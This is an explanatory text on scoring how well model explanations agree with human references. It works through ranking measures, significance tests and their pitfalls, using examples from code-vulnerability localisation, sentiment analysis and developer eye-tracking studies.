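The simplest measure, the top-k hit rate, is the share of inputs for which the explanation places at least one marked part in its top k. Recall at k is the share of marked parts in the top k. In the example, recall at 3 is 2/3 because line 7 ranks fifth.

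The pointing game, a common test for heatmaps, is a top-1 hit rate for images. The researcher finds the pixel with the highest score and counts a hit if it lies inside the box or outline that people drew around the object. Only the top pixel counts, so the rest of the heatmap could be random without changing the result. Large objects are also easier to hit. If a dog fills 60% of a picture, a pixel chosen at random lands on it 60% of the time.

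The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first marked part. It is 1 for the example because line 3 comes first. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over many inputs. If the first marked lines of three functions have ranks 1, 2 and 10, the reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the MRR is 0.53. Dropping from first to second place lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, while dropping from ninth to tenth lowers it by about 0.01.

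Average precision covers all the marked parts. Each time a reader going down the list reaches a marked part, the researcher calculates the precision of everything read so far, then averages these values:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76

The mean of this value over many inputs is the mean average precision.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also covers the whole list. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate (the share of unmarked parts selected) as the cutoff moves down the list. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked part ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one marked and one unmarked line. Line 3 ranks above all seven unmarked lines, line 6 above six of them and line 7 above five, so the AUC is 18/21, or 0.86. A random order would average 0.5.

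Researchers who study code also measure reading effort. One measure, the initial false alarm, is the number of clean lines a developer reads before reaching the first faulty one. Another is the share of faulty lines found within a fixed part of the code, such as the top-ranked 20% of lines. In the example, the initial false alarm is 0, and the top 20% is two lines, which include one of A's three faulty lines.

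The table compares the example with two other orders of the same ten lines.

| Measure | Marked lines at ranks 1, 3, 5 | At ranks 1, 9, 10 | At ranks 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 hit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Initial false alarm | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall at 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Recall within 20% of the lines | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average precision | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
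| Area under the ROC curve | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Reciprocal rank is perfect for ranks 1, 9 and 10, although two of the three marked lines are at the bottom. This is acceptable if one line is enough to lead the developer to the flaw, but not if the developer needs to see all three to repair it. Recall at 3 reveals the problem, but it doesn't depend on the order below third place, so it would stay at 0.67 if line 7 dropped from fifth to last.

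The area under the curve is the same for ranks 1, 3, 5 and ranks 2, 3, 4, because a wrongly ordered pair counts the same anywhere in the list. But a developer who reads only the first line would find a hit in the first order and not in the second. Average precision distinguishes all three orders, but a value of 0.64 doesn't translate into a number of lines to read. The initial false alarm does, though it doesn't measure how the lines after the first hit are ordered.

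These measures all treat a line as either marked or unmarked. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also works with graded references. It divides each part's grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the highest sum any order could reach. With the grades used earlier (1 for lines 3 and 6, 0.5 for lines 5 and 7), the example scores 2.01 out of a possible 2.10, or 0.96. Line 5, which is ranked second, counted as a mistake under A's marks, but here it adds to the score.

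If experts rank all the parts, a researcher can compare their ranking with the explanation's using a rank correlation or rank-biased overlap, a similarity score between 0 and 1 for ranked lists. Cao and colleagues list rank-biased overlap under correctness, where it compares rankings from different explainers.

### Ties, long inputs and empty references

Two lines with the same score have no natural order. Suppose lines 5 and 6 both had 17.5 points. If the program places line 6 first, the marked lines have ranks 1, 2 and 5 and average precision is 0.87. If it places line 5 first, average precision is 0.76. A researcher can average over the possible orders, which gives 0.81, or report the best and worst cases. For the area under the curve, the standard solution is to count a tied pair as half right, which gives 18.5/21, or 0.88.

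Many ties can make a score meaningless. An explanation that gives every line 10 points contains no information about the flaw. If the program breaks the ties by line number, A's lines have ranks 3, 6 and 7, and average precision is 0.37. If it happens to store the marked lines first and keeps that order when sorting, the same explanation gets a perfect score on every measure that can reach 1 with the chosen cutoff.

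The length of the input also affects some of these scores. Suppose the function had 90 more unmarked lines, all ranked below the original ten. A developer would still have to read the same five lines to see all of A's, and reciprocal rank, recall at 3 and average precision would not change. But the area under the curve would rise from 0.86 to 0.99, because A's lines would also rank above the 90 new ones. Recall within 20% of the lines would rise from 0.33 to 1, because 20% would now mean 20 lines.

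A fixed k causes the opposite problem, because it makes short inputs easy. Recall at 10 is always 1 for a ten-line function, no matter how poorly the explanation orders the lines. An average over functions of very different lengths therefore depends partly on how many short ones the dataset contains. Reporting results by length would show how large this effect is.

Some inputs, such as a function without a flaw, have no relevant part. Recall, reciprocal rank, average precision and the area under the curve are then undefined, as recall was for the network attacks without expected features. If 20 of 100 functions have no marked line and the MRR for the other 80 is 0.75, counting the 20 as 0 lowers the MRR to 0.60. It makes more sense to leave these functions out and report how many there were. But if a function has a marked line and the explanation never lists it, a reciprocal rank of 0 is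 appropriate because the explanation failed.

### Ranked lines of code

All three papers that Cao and colleagues place in the ranking-based family rank lines or statements of code. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations*, the paper on IVDetect, trained a detector on two datasets and tested its explanations on a third that includes the developers' fixes. The reference consists of the statements that the fix changed. The researchers scored explanations only for vulnerable functions that the detector had flagged, since functions without a flaw have no fix to compare with.

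Besides accuracy, the paper reports the average rank of the first changed statement and of all changed statements. The table gives both, along with accuracy for explanations of ten statements. The attention method uses the weights that a type of graph neural network learns for the links between statements.

| Explainer | Mean first rank | Mean average rank | Accuracy, ten statements |
|---|---|---|---|
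| Attention method | 4.8 | 6.3 | 0.65 |
| Gradient method | 4.2 | 5.6 | 0.67 |
| GNNExplainer | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.73 |

GNNExplainer is best in every column, but both averages leave out changed statements that the explanation did not select, so an explainer can get a better average rank by finding less of the flaw. In the ten-line function, A's lines have an average rank of 3. If the explanation contained only lines 3 and 5, the average would improve to 1, because lines 6 and 7 would no longer count.

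The mean first rank also leaves out functions in which the explanation finds nothing. With ten statements, these make up 27% of functions for GNNExplainer and 35% for the attention method. MRR counts them as 0. If each larger explanation contains the smaller ones, the paper's accuracies for one to ten statements imply an MRR of about 0.29 for GNNExplainer, 0.23 for the gradient method and 0.22 for the attention method. The last two are nearly equal, although their mean first ranks differ by 0.6.

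The paper also has a rule for fixes that only add code. An explanation counts as correct if it contains any statement that depends on an added statement or that an added statement depends on. If the fix for the ten-line function were a length check after line 3, line 3 would qualify because it supplies the length. But if a failed check ends the function, all the later lines depend on the check, so most of the function might qualify and almost any explanation would count as correct.

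#### Whole releases

*Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) ranks lines across much more code. Its method, LINE-DP, first predicts which files of a Java program are defective, based on the words and names (tokens) they contain. For each file with a predicted probability above 0.5, LIME scores the tokens by their influence on the prediction. LINE-DP keeps the 20 tokens with the highest positive scores and ranks the lines by how many of these tokens they contain.

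Ranking lines by token count discards most of the information in LIME's scores. In the paper's illustration, "node" scores 0.8 and "current" scores 0.1, yet a line with two tokens like "current" would rank above a line with only "node". Counting also favors long lines, which have room for more tokens. Ties are likely because many lines probably contain just one or two of the 20 tokens.

The data cover 32 releases of nine open-source systems. The reference consists of lines that developers later changed in bug fixes. The researchers identified these fixes by searching the descriptions of code changes for bug report numbers, because this produces fewer false positives than searching for words such as "bug".

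The researchers compare LINE-DP with six alternatives, which handle ties differently. PMD, a tool that checks code against fixed rules, gives each warning one of four priorities, so ties are common. ErrorProne, a similar tool, gives no priorities, so they rank its warnings by line number to imitate a developer reading from top to bottom. Another alternative both selects and ranks lines at random.

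The paper's measures include the initial false alarm and recall within a fixed percentage of the code. The releases have between about 74,000 and 568,000 lines, so 20% of a release is roughly 15,000 to 114,000 lines. Recall within 20% can help a team plan a large review, but it is a poor guide to what one developer will find in an afternoon. The initial false alarm is a better guide to that because it is a number of lines.

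LINE-DP's line scores also depend on the file predictions, because a faulty line in a file that the model classifies as clean never enters the ranking. The file model is moderately accurate, with a median correlation between predicted and actual labels of 0.35 within a release and 0.18 across releases, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A low recall could therefore mean that the model missed the file, even if LIME would have identified the right lines. The IVDetect paper avoids this by scoring only correctly flagged functions, but its results then don't show how well the whole system would work for a developer.

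#### Statements in smart contracts

*Reentrancy Vulnerability Detection and Localization* (2023) studies smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain. In a reentrancy attack, another program calls back into a contract before the contract has updated its records, for example to withdraw the same money twice. The paper's tool, ReVulDL, decides whether a contract has this flaw, then uses an explanation method to rank the suspicious statements. In a study of 47,398 contracts, it ranked 70.38% of the vulnerable statements in the top ten.

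This figure is recall at 10 over all vulnerable statements together, and it can differ widely from other top-10 figures. Suppose one contract has a single vulnerable statement and another has nine, and their top-ten lists include the single statement and four of the nine. Recall over all the statements is five out of ten, or 50%. The average recall of the two contracts is 72%, and the hit rate, the share of contracts with at least one hit, is 100%. Contracts with more vulnerable statements count for more in the first figure, while all contracts count equally in the other two. Contract length also matters, since ten statements may be a small part of one contract and most of another.

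### Words ranked by experts

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) used rankings to compare explanations of text classifiers with human judgment. The study tested six explanation methods on five language models with 14.5 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. Three machine-learning experts ranked the most important words in 100 reviews and 100 tweets.

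The table gives the mean average precision for three of the models. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output among the input words by working backwards through the network. Grad-CAM and input × gradient use gradients, and the attention method shows the weights the model uses to combine words.

| Method | Reviews: TinyBERT | Reviews: BERT-base | Reviews: DeBERTa | Tweets: TinyBERT | Tweets: BERT-base | Tweets: DeBERTa |
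|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Input × gradient | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Mersha and colleagues conclude that LIME agrees best with human reasoning and improves as models grow. LIME has the highest score in five of the six columns, but LRP and SHAP both score higher for BERT-base on tweets. LIME also scores lower for BERT-base than for the much smaller TinyBERT on both kinds of text. LRP ranks second for TinyBERT and second to last for DeBERTa on reviews, so the ranking of the methods depends on the model.

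These values are not comparable with average precision in other studies, because Mersha and colleagues count a word as correct only if it has the same rank in both lists. In their worked example, the experts rank the words "fantastic", "fascinating", "absolutely", "delightful" and "movie". The explanation ranks the same words but swaps the last two. Standard average precision would be 1, because all five words are relevant. Their version gives 0.6, because only the first three words have the same rank in both lists.

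The argument for the strict rule is that fields such as medicine and aviation need exact agreement with human priorities. However, the rule can't distinguish a slight disagreement from a complete one. If the explanation moved "movie" from last place to first and kept the other four words in order, every word would be in the wrong place and the score would be 0. An explanation that listed five irrelevant words would also get 0. A graded measure such as nDCG would penalise the misplaced word and still give credit for the rest.

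LIME's score of 0.97 on film reviews is also hard to explain under the strict rule. With five ranked words per review, the smallest error lowers a review's score by 0.2, so at least 84% of the reviews would need a perfect match. Agreement that close would be remarkable even between two people, and the paper doesn't report how well its three experts agreed with each other. The experts may have ranked only one or two words in many reviews, or the actual calculation may have been less strict than the worked example.

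### A word that should rank low

When people expect a part not to matter, a coherent explanation should place it near the bottom. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) tested such a case on language models that predict the next word of a sentence. Their method, SyntaxShap, is a variant of SHAP that calculates a word's influence by adding the word to groups of other words, chosen according to the sentence's grammatical structure.

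One test of SyntaxShap used predictions that ignore a negation, as when a model completes "A father is not a" with "father". People would expect "not" to rank low if it had no effect on the prediction. Mistral 7B made 22 such predictions, and SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them.

Amara and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the model's reasoning and human expectations, since SyntaxShap's explanations were the most faithful of those they compared for this model and dataset. The expectation itself may also be wrong. The word "not" could make "father" much less probable but still leave it as the most probable next word. An explanation that ranked "not" first would then be correct, even though the output doesn't show the word's strong influence.

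Twenty-two predictions from one model are also a small sample. The sentences in the dataset average only 5.5 tokens, so even a random order would put the negation first in nearly a fifth of cases.

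## Testing whether agreement exceeds chance

Even an explanation that picks lines at random will sometimes match the reference. The top three lines of the ten-line function include two of the three that annotator A marked. Three lines picked at random could have matched as many, so this overlap alone does not establish good agreement.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the result has an uninteresting cause. Here, the null hypothesis is that the explanation's three lines were chosen at random. The p-value is the probability of agreement at least as high as that observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure how strong the agreement is. Strength is measured by an effect size, such as an F1 score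 or the number of correct lines beyond what chance would give.

Researchers test coherence to find out whether an explanation agrees with people more than expected by chance, whether one explanation method agrees with people more than another does, and whether models agree with people as well as people agree with each other. These questions have different null hypotheses, so a small p-value for one doesn't answer the others.

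### Agreement above chance

There are 120 ways to choose three lines from ten. One contains all three of A's lines and 21 contain exactly two, so a random choice matches at least two with probability 22/120, or 0.18. Random choices match 0.9 lines on average, which is the chance baseline. The explanation's two matches are more than twice this baseline, but a random choice would match at least as many almost one time in five.

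Annotator B marked lines 3, 5 and 6, so B also shares two lines with A, and the p-value is again 0.18. By this test, two experts looking at the same flaw don't agree significantly either, because a single short function provides too little information to distinguish expertise from chance.

The rank-sum test, also known as the Mann-Whitney U test, uses the full order of the lines, which contains a little more information. It adds up the ranks of the marked lines. For A, these ranks are 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 9, and the lowest possible sum is 6. Of the 120 possible sets of three ranks, seven have a sum of 9 or less, so p is 7/120, or 0.058. This is a one-sided p-value, which counts only results that favour the explanation. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, which doubles p to 0.12. The researcher should choose between the two before seeing the data.

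The rank sum is closely related to the area under the ROC curve. Each point above the minimum of 6 corresponds to one pair in which an unmarked line ranks above a marked one. Here there are three such pairs out of 21, which gives the area of 0.86 calculated earlier. The area is the effect size, and the rank-sum test provides its p-value.

Some references are too small for any explanation to reach significance. If a patch changed only line 5 out of ten, a random ranking would put that line first one time in ten, so even a perfect explanation would have a p-value of 0.10.

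Testing many functions together solves this problem. Suppose an explanation method matches two of three marked lines on average over 20 independent functions like the example. That makes 40 matches, and chance would give 18. The number of matches in one random choice has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) of 0.7, so the total over 20 functions has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √20, or 3.1. The researcher divides the excess by this:

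z = (40 − 18) / 3.1 ≈ 7

A z of 7 or more would occur by chance about once in a trillion trials. Even two functions with four matches between them would give a p-value of 0.04. The effect size is two matching lines per function in all these cases, but the strength of the evidence differs.

#### Choosing a realistic form of chance

Assuming that lines are drawn separately at random makes the calculation easy, but it is often unrealistic because flaws tend to occupy neighbouring lines and many explanations select neighbouring lines too. Suppose the reference consists of lines 5, 6 and 7, and the explanation is a random block of three neighbouring lines. Ten lines contain eight such blocks, and three of them include at least two reference lines. The probability of matching at least two lines by chance is therefore 0.38, about twice the 0.18 for three lines drawn separately, so a test that assumes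 separate draws would exaggerate the evidence.

An explanation method may also have a general bias that increases its agreement with the references. If it favours long lines, and long lines contain more flaws, it will do better than random choice even if its scores have nothing to do with the function in question. One remedy is to swap explanations between functions of similar length and recalculate the agreement many times. The swapped explanations keep the method's bias but lose any specific connection to the code. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the swapped explanations agree with the references at least as well as the real ones do.

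### Comparing two explanation methods

Suppose a researcher calculates the average precision of two explanation methods, P and Q, on the same six functions.

| Function | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Method Q | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Difference | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.23 | +0.08 |

Both methods could be far above chance without differing from each other, so the null hypothesis is now that each difference is as likely to favour Q as P. The paired Wilcoxon test, or signed-rank test, ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of those that favour Q. Only function 4 favours Q, and its difference is the smallest, so the sum is 1. Six differences can have 64 combinations of signs, and two of these give a sum of 1 or less. The one-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.03, and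 the two-sided one is 0.06.

The pairing matters because some functions are harder for both methods. A rank-sum test that treated the 12 scores as two unrelated groups would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.15, because the variation between functions would hide the difference between methods.

Cliff's delta is an effect size for such comparisons. The researcher compares every score of P with every score of Q:

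delta = (comparisons that P wins − comparisons that Q wins) / all comparisons

P scores higher in 25 of the 36 comparisons and Q in 11, so delta is (25 − 11)/36, or about 0.39. Delta ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither method tends to score higher. It measures how far apart the two sets of scores are, but because it ignores the pairing, it doesn't measure how consistently P outscores Q on the same function.

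*Towards Usable Neural Comment Generation via Code-Comment Linkage Interpretation* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a paired test to compare programmers' work with and without an explanation. Its tool, CCLink, explains automatically generated code comments by linking each key phrase to the code that produced it. The researchers asked 32 programmers with over five years of Java experience to correct the comments on 20 methods each, ten with the links and ten without.

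The programmers took an average of 94 seconds per comment with the links and 129 without them. Their corrected comments were also closer to the original human-written ones with the links, as BLEU was 0.11 higher and the edit distance (the number of words to change) was 1.27 lower. Jiang and colleagues used paired t-tests, which compare the average difference with its variation between participants. For all three measures, they rejected the null hypothesis that the links make no difference on average. The t values were 6.9 for time, 15.1 for BLEU and 12.8 for edit distance, and any value above 2.74 was significant at their threshold of 0.01.

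The t value for time implies a saving of roughly 25 to 46 seconds per comment (a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data). If everyone started with the ten comments without links, practice may explain part of the saving.

Cao and colleagues list this study under coherence, but its three tests concern usefulness. BLEU compares the programmers' corrected comments, not the links, with a human reference. A link could save time by pointing to code the programmer would not have thought of.

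Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that is closer to coherence. They correlated the contribution CCLink assigned to words in the code with those words' similarity in meaning to the phrase, according to an embedding model. One version of CCLink had correlations between 0.08 and 0.40 on six datasets, while a simple method that deletes whole lines had correlations between −0.14 and 0.08. This measure compares explanations with general knowledge of word meanings, and the simple method is a more informative baseline than zero.

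### Correlating an explanation with human attention

When people rank the parts of an input or look at some for longer than others, a researcher can calculate Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average for unrelated orders. If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of parts and d is the difference between a part's two ranks.

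The explanation orders its top five lines as 3, 5, 6, 2, 7. Suppose an expert orders the same lines as 6, 3, 7, 2, 5.

| Line | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert's rank | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| d² | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. Of the 120 possible orders of five lines, 57 agree with the expert at least this well, so the p-value is 0.48. With only five lines, ρ would have to be at least 0.90 to be significant in a one-sided test.

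The result also depends heavily on which lines the researcher includes. If the expert ranked the other five lines below these, in the same order as the explanation, ρ over all ten lines would be 0.89. If the expert ranked those five in reverse order, ρ would still be 0.65. Most of that correlation comes from agreeing on which half of the function matters less, which can be easy when that half consists of brackets and declarations.

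Abid, Cai and Jiang (2023), in *Interpreting CodeBERT for semantic code clone detection*, correlated SHAP scores for CodeBERT with human judgments. They used the model to detect semantic clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing but may look different. They labelled statements in a sample of Java and Python clone pairs by how much each contributed to the code's core function.

This comparison concerns prior knowledge, because the labels record what people consider important in the code. The usual null hypothesis for a correlation is no relationship. Abid and colleagues report "only a weak correlation", which describes the effect size. A weak correlation can be highly significant in a large sample, so we can't tell from this phrase whether the agreement exceeded chance.

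In a later study, *Measuring model alignment for code clone detection using causal interpretation*, Abid, Cai and Jiang (2025) ranked clone detectors from most to least aligned. A researcher can use a paired test on the same clone pairs to check whether neighbouring models in such a ranking really differ.

#### Reading blurred code

*Thinking Like a Developer?* (Paltenghi and Pradel, 2021) compared people with models that summarise code. It used the models' attention weights, which the models use to combine words, as the explanations. Researchers dispute whether these weights explain a model's output, but the weights are easy to obtain.

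Pradel (2023), in a talk with the same title, described the procedure. Participants read the body of a Java method and suggested a name for it. All the code was blurred at first, and moving the mouse over a word made it readable for a moment. The researchers collected 1,508 records from 91 participants, covering 250 methods from ten projects. They calculated Spearman's correlation between human and model attention for each method.

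The table gives the results for two models, a convolutional network (CNN) and a transformer. Copy attention is a separate set of weights for deciding which input words to reuse in the output. The last column includes only methods for which the model suggested a name with an F1 score of at least 0.5.

| Model and type of attention | All methods | Accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
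| CNN, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Copy attention agreed with people's attention fairly well. The transformer's regular attention correlated negatively with people's, so it tended to favour words that people looked at less. Pradel attributes this partly to the model attending to syntax and ignoring words that matter to developers.

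Pradel concludes that more human-like predictions are more accurate. The null hypothesis for testing this claim is that agreement is the same for accurate and inaccurate predictions. Rejecting it would not show that human-like attention causes accuracy. For instance, if the right name appears in the body of a method, both people and models can find it easily and will attend to the same words. Pradel's talk gives the correlations without p-values, but Paltenghi later tested the same idea with different co-authors.

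### People as a yardstick

Agreement between people is a useful yardstick for a model's agreement with a person. If two people reach a correlation of only 0.50 with each other, a model that reaches 0.49 with a person is about as close to that person as another person is. Kappa can measure how well people agree on marked lines, and for attention a researcher can use the same correlation to compare people with each other and the model with people.

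*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023) compared the attention of two bug-repair models, SequenceR and Recoder, with that of developers doing the same task. The models' attention had correlations of 0.35 and 0.44 with the developers', while the developers had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. Both models' correlations are clearly above zero but lower than the correlation between developers. A separate test is needed to determine whether this gap is larger than sampling variation would allow. Its null hypothesis is that the models agree with developers as much as developers agree with each other.

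A model can agree with developers more closely than they agree with each other, so the figure for people is not an upper limit. Suppose each developer's attention is a shared pattern plus random personal variation. If two developers have a correlation of 0.56, a model that captured the shared pattern perfectly would have a correlation of about √0.56, or 0.75, with each of them, because it would have no personal variation of its own.

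Agreement between a model and people also has to be measured on the same basis as agreement among people. Averaging several people's attention removes much of the personal variation, so a model agrees better with an average than with individuals. With the same assumptions, a model that has a correlation of 0.44 with individual developers would have one of about 0.57 with the average of ten. A researcher who compared this figure with the 0.56 between individuals would wrongly conclude that the model agrees with developers as well as they agree with each other.

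#### Where developers look next

Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, used an eye tracker and an ordinary code editor because they considered the blurred interface unnatural. They recruited 25 developers from a large software company, who answered questions such as whether two parts of a program could wait for each other forever. The 45 tasks consisted of three questions about each of five programs in Python, C++ and C#. The researchers obtained 92 valid sessions. They also gave the same tasks to three language models with 6 to 16 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

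For each task, the researchers calculated Spearman's correlation between the time a developer spent looking at each character and the model's attention to it. The correlation was 0.22 for CodeGen and 0.20 for InCoder, both trained on code, and 0.04 for GPT-J, trained mainly on ordinary text. They report that the first two are significantly higher than the third. The null hypothesis is that the models agree with developers equally well, so the test doesn't show whether any model's agreement exceeds chance. It also measures agreement with prior knowledge only indirectly, because where developers look depends on how they search code as well as what they know about it.

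Paltenghi and colleagues also tested whether agreement was higher when the developer and the model both answered correctly than when both were wrong. Agreement was significantly higher for InCoder (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹), but the differences for CodeGen and GPT-J were not significant.

They then tried to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their method, follow-up attention, compares neighbouring layers of the model. It links two words strongly if the words that attend to one of them in one layer also attend to the other in the next. The table compares the method's predictions for CodeGen with agreement between developers. Top-3 overlap is the share of the three most likely next lines that two predictions have in common.

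| Measure | Follow-up attention and developers | Between developers |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Top-3 overlap | 47% | 42.3% |

The model scores below the human baseline on one measure and above it on the other, though both measures use the same eye movements. Paltenghi and colleagues call the second result surprising. Differences between developers could explain it, since one developer's session doesn't reliably predict another's.

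The study also shows why random choice can be too easy a baseline. Developers mostly move to nearby lines, and a rule that always predicted nearby lines, regardless of what the code said, did better than one that predicted other occurrences of the same word. Follow-up attention outperformed both rules, which is better evidence of agreement than outperforming random choice.

#### Models trained on eye movements

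*Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) presented a transformer trained on eye-tracking data. The model's predictions matched a group's attention about as well as an individual participant's attention did. According to the paper, neural networks tend to attend more strongly than people do to the names of called methods, and this model's predictions were closer to the human pattern.

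This result shows that programmers' attention to code has enough in common for a model to learn the shared pattern. It is weaker evidence that models trained for other purposes attend to code as people do, because this model, like ToxiSpanSE, was trained on the same kind of data as its reference. A model could also agree with the group more closely than an individual programmer does, since an individual's attention includes personal variation that a prediction of the group's attention need not include.

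### Ways a test can mislead

#### Observations that are not independent

The calculation for 20 functions assumed that each function provided independent evidence. The words or characters within a single input aren't independent, because neighbouring ones get similar attention. An eye tracker can't tell exactly which character a person is looking at, so Paltenghi and colleagues credited each glance to a block of 27 characters, nine across and three down.

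Suppose a file has 2,000 characters and a correlation of 0.05 with the model's attention. If a researcher treats the characters as independent, the two-sided p-value is 0.03. If each block of 27 characters counts as one observation, there are only 74 observations and p is about 0.67. Researchers usually solve this by calculating one score per input and testing the scores across inputs.

Paltenghi and colleagues calculated one correlation for each pairing of a developer's session with a model's answer. They then used rank-sum tests to compare programming languages, treating the pairings as independent. But each model answered every task three times, so each session appears three times. Their published p-values match a calculation with 276 pairings, although there were only 92 sessions.

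The table shows a rough recalculation with one observation per session. The recalculation assumes that a model's attention is nearly the same across its three answers to a task, which is likely, since the code is identical each time. The third column is the share of comparisons in which the C# pairing has the higher correlation.

| Model | C# compared with | Share won by C# | Published p | Recalculated p |
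|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | C++ | 0.74 | 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| CodeGen | Python | 0.80 | below 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| InCoder | C++ | 0.78 | below 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| InCoder | Python | 0.80 | below 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| GPT-J | C++ | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| GPT-J | Python | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The results for CodeGen and InCoder remain significant, but the one significant difference for GPT-J no longer is. That difference was also in the opposite direction, with lower agreement on C# than on Python. Even the recalculated p-values are probably too small, because each developer completed several sessions and worked in only one language. The 16 C++ sessions may come from only four or five people, so variation among individual developers could explain part of the difference between languages.

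#### Many comparisons

A researcher who runs 20 independent tests when every null hypothesis is true has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Paltenghi and colleagues ran nine tests on programming languages (the six above and three comparing C++ with Python), so the threshold would be 0.0056. The published p-value of 0.02 for GPT-J would be above this threshold even without the recalculation.

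The number of comparisons grows quickly in large benchmarks. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 explanation methods using 20 measures of correctness, stability and complexity. Seventeen methods form 136 pairs, so even if none of the methods differed, about seven pairs would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance on any one measure.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether different measures of the same property ranked a method consistently. The null hypothesis was that the ranks vary as much as random ones. For four of the methods, only about 27% of these tests were significant. At their threshold of 0.1, about 10% would have been significant by chance alone. The same reasoning applies to any large set of coherence tests, though they did not measure coherence themselves.

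Researchers don't always report every comparison they make. For the ten-line function, the probability that a random choice matches at least as many of A's lines is 0.18 with the top three lines, 0.33 with the top four and 0.08 with the top five. Choosing the best cutoff after seeing the results makes the p-value too low, just as it inflates F1. So does choosing the best of several explanation methods and testing it on the same data.

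#### Tiny effects in large samples

A very large sample can make a negligible effect statistically significant. Suppose an explanation method matches an average of 0.92 lines out of A's three over 10,000 functions, where chance would give 0.90. The z value is 2.9 and the one-sided p-value is 0.002. Yet a developer using the method would find only two more flawed lines per hundred functions than by choosing lines at random. Reporting the effect size next to the p-value makes it clear how small the improvement is.

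#### Results that are not significant

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that an explanation disagrees with people. The two annotators' p-value was 0.18, for example, and it would be a mistake to read that as disagreement. Similarly, the results for CodeGen and GPT-J don't show that agreement with developers is unrelated to correct answers in those models. There may be no relationship, or it may be too weak to detect in 92 sessions.

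A confidence interval helps distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a method matches 1.2 marked lines on average over five functions like the example. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, so the researcher can't rule out either the chance level of 0.9 or agreement at twice that level. If the average were 0.9 over 20 functions, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.2. The researcher could then rule out agreement at twice the chance level, but not a smaller improvement on chance.

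## Choosing a measure and its settings

A significance test does not account for the choice of measure. Method P had a higher average precision than method Q on five of the six functions in the comparison, but using F1 instead might have led to a different conclusion. The result also depends on the reference, the cutoff and several minor settings.

### Two explanations of the same function

Suppose the ten-line function is the first of those six functions. Explanation P is the one used so far, which ranks lines 3, 5, 6, 2 and 7 highest, in that order. Explanation Q, from the other method, starts with lines 1, 6, 3 and 7. Annotator A's lines 3, 6 and 7 have ranks 1, 3 and 5 in P and ranks 3, 2 and 4 in Q.

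| Measure | P | Q | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, top three lines | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| F1, top four lines | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Average precision | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

P does better on two measures, Q does better on one, and they tie on the other two. A developer who reads three lines sees lines 3 and 6 with either explanation. A developer who reads four lines sees the whole flaw with Q but misses line 7 with P. A developer who stops at the first relevant line finds it immediately with P but has to read one irrelevant line first with Q.

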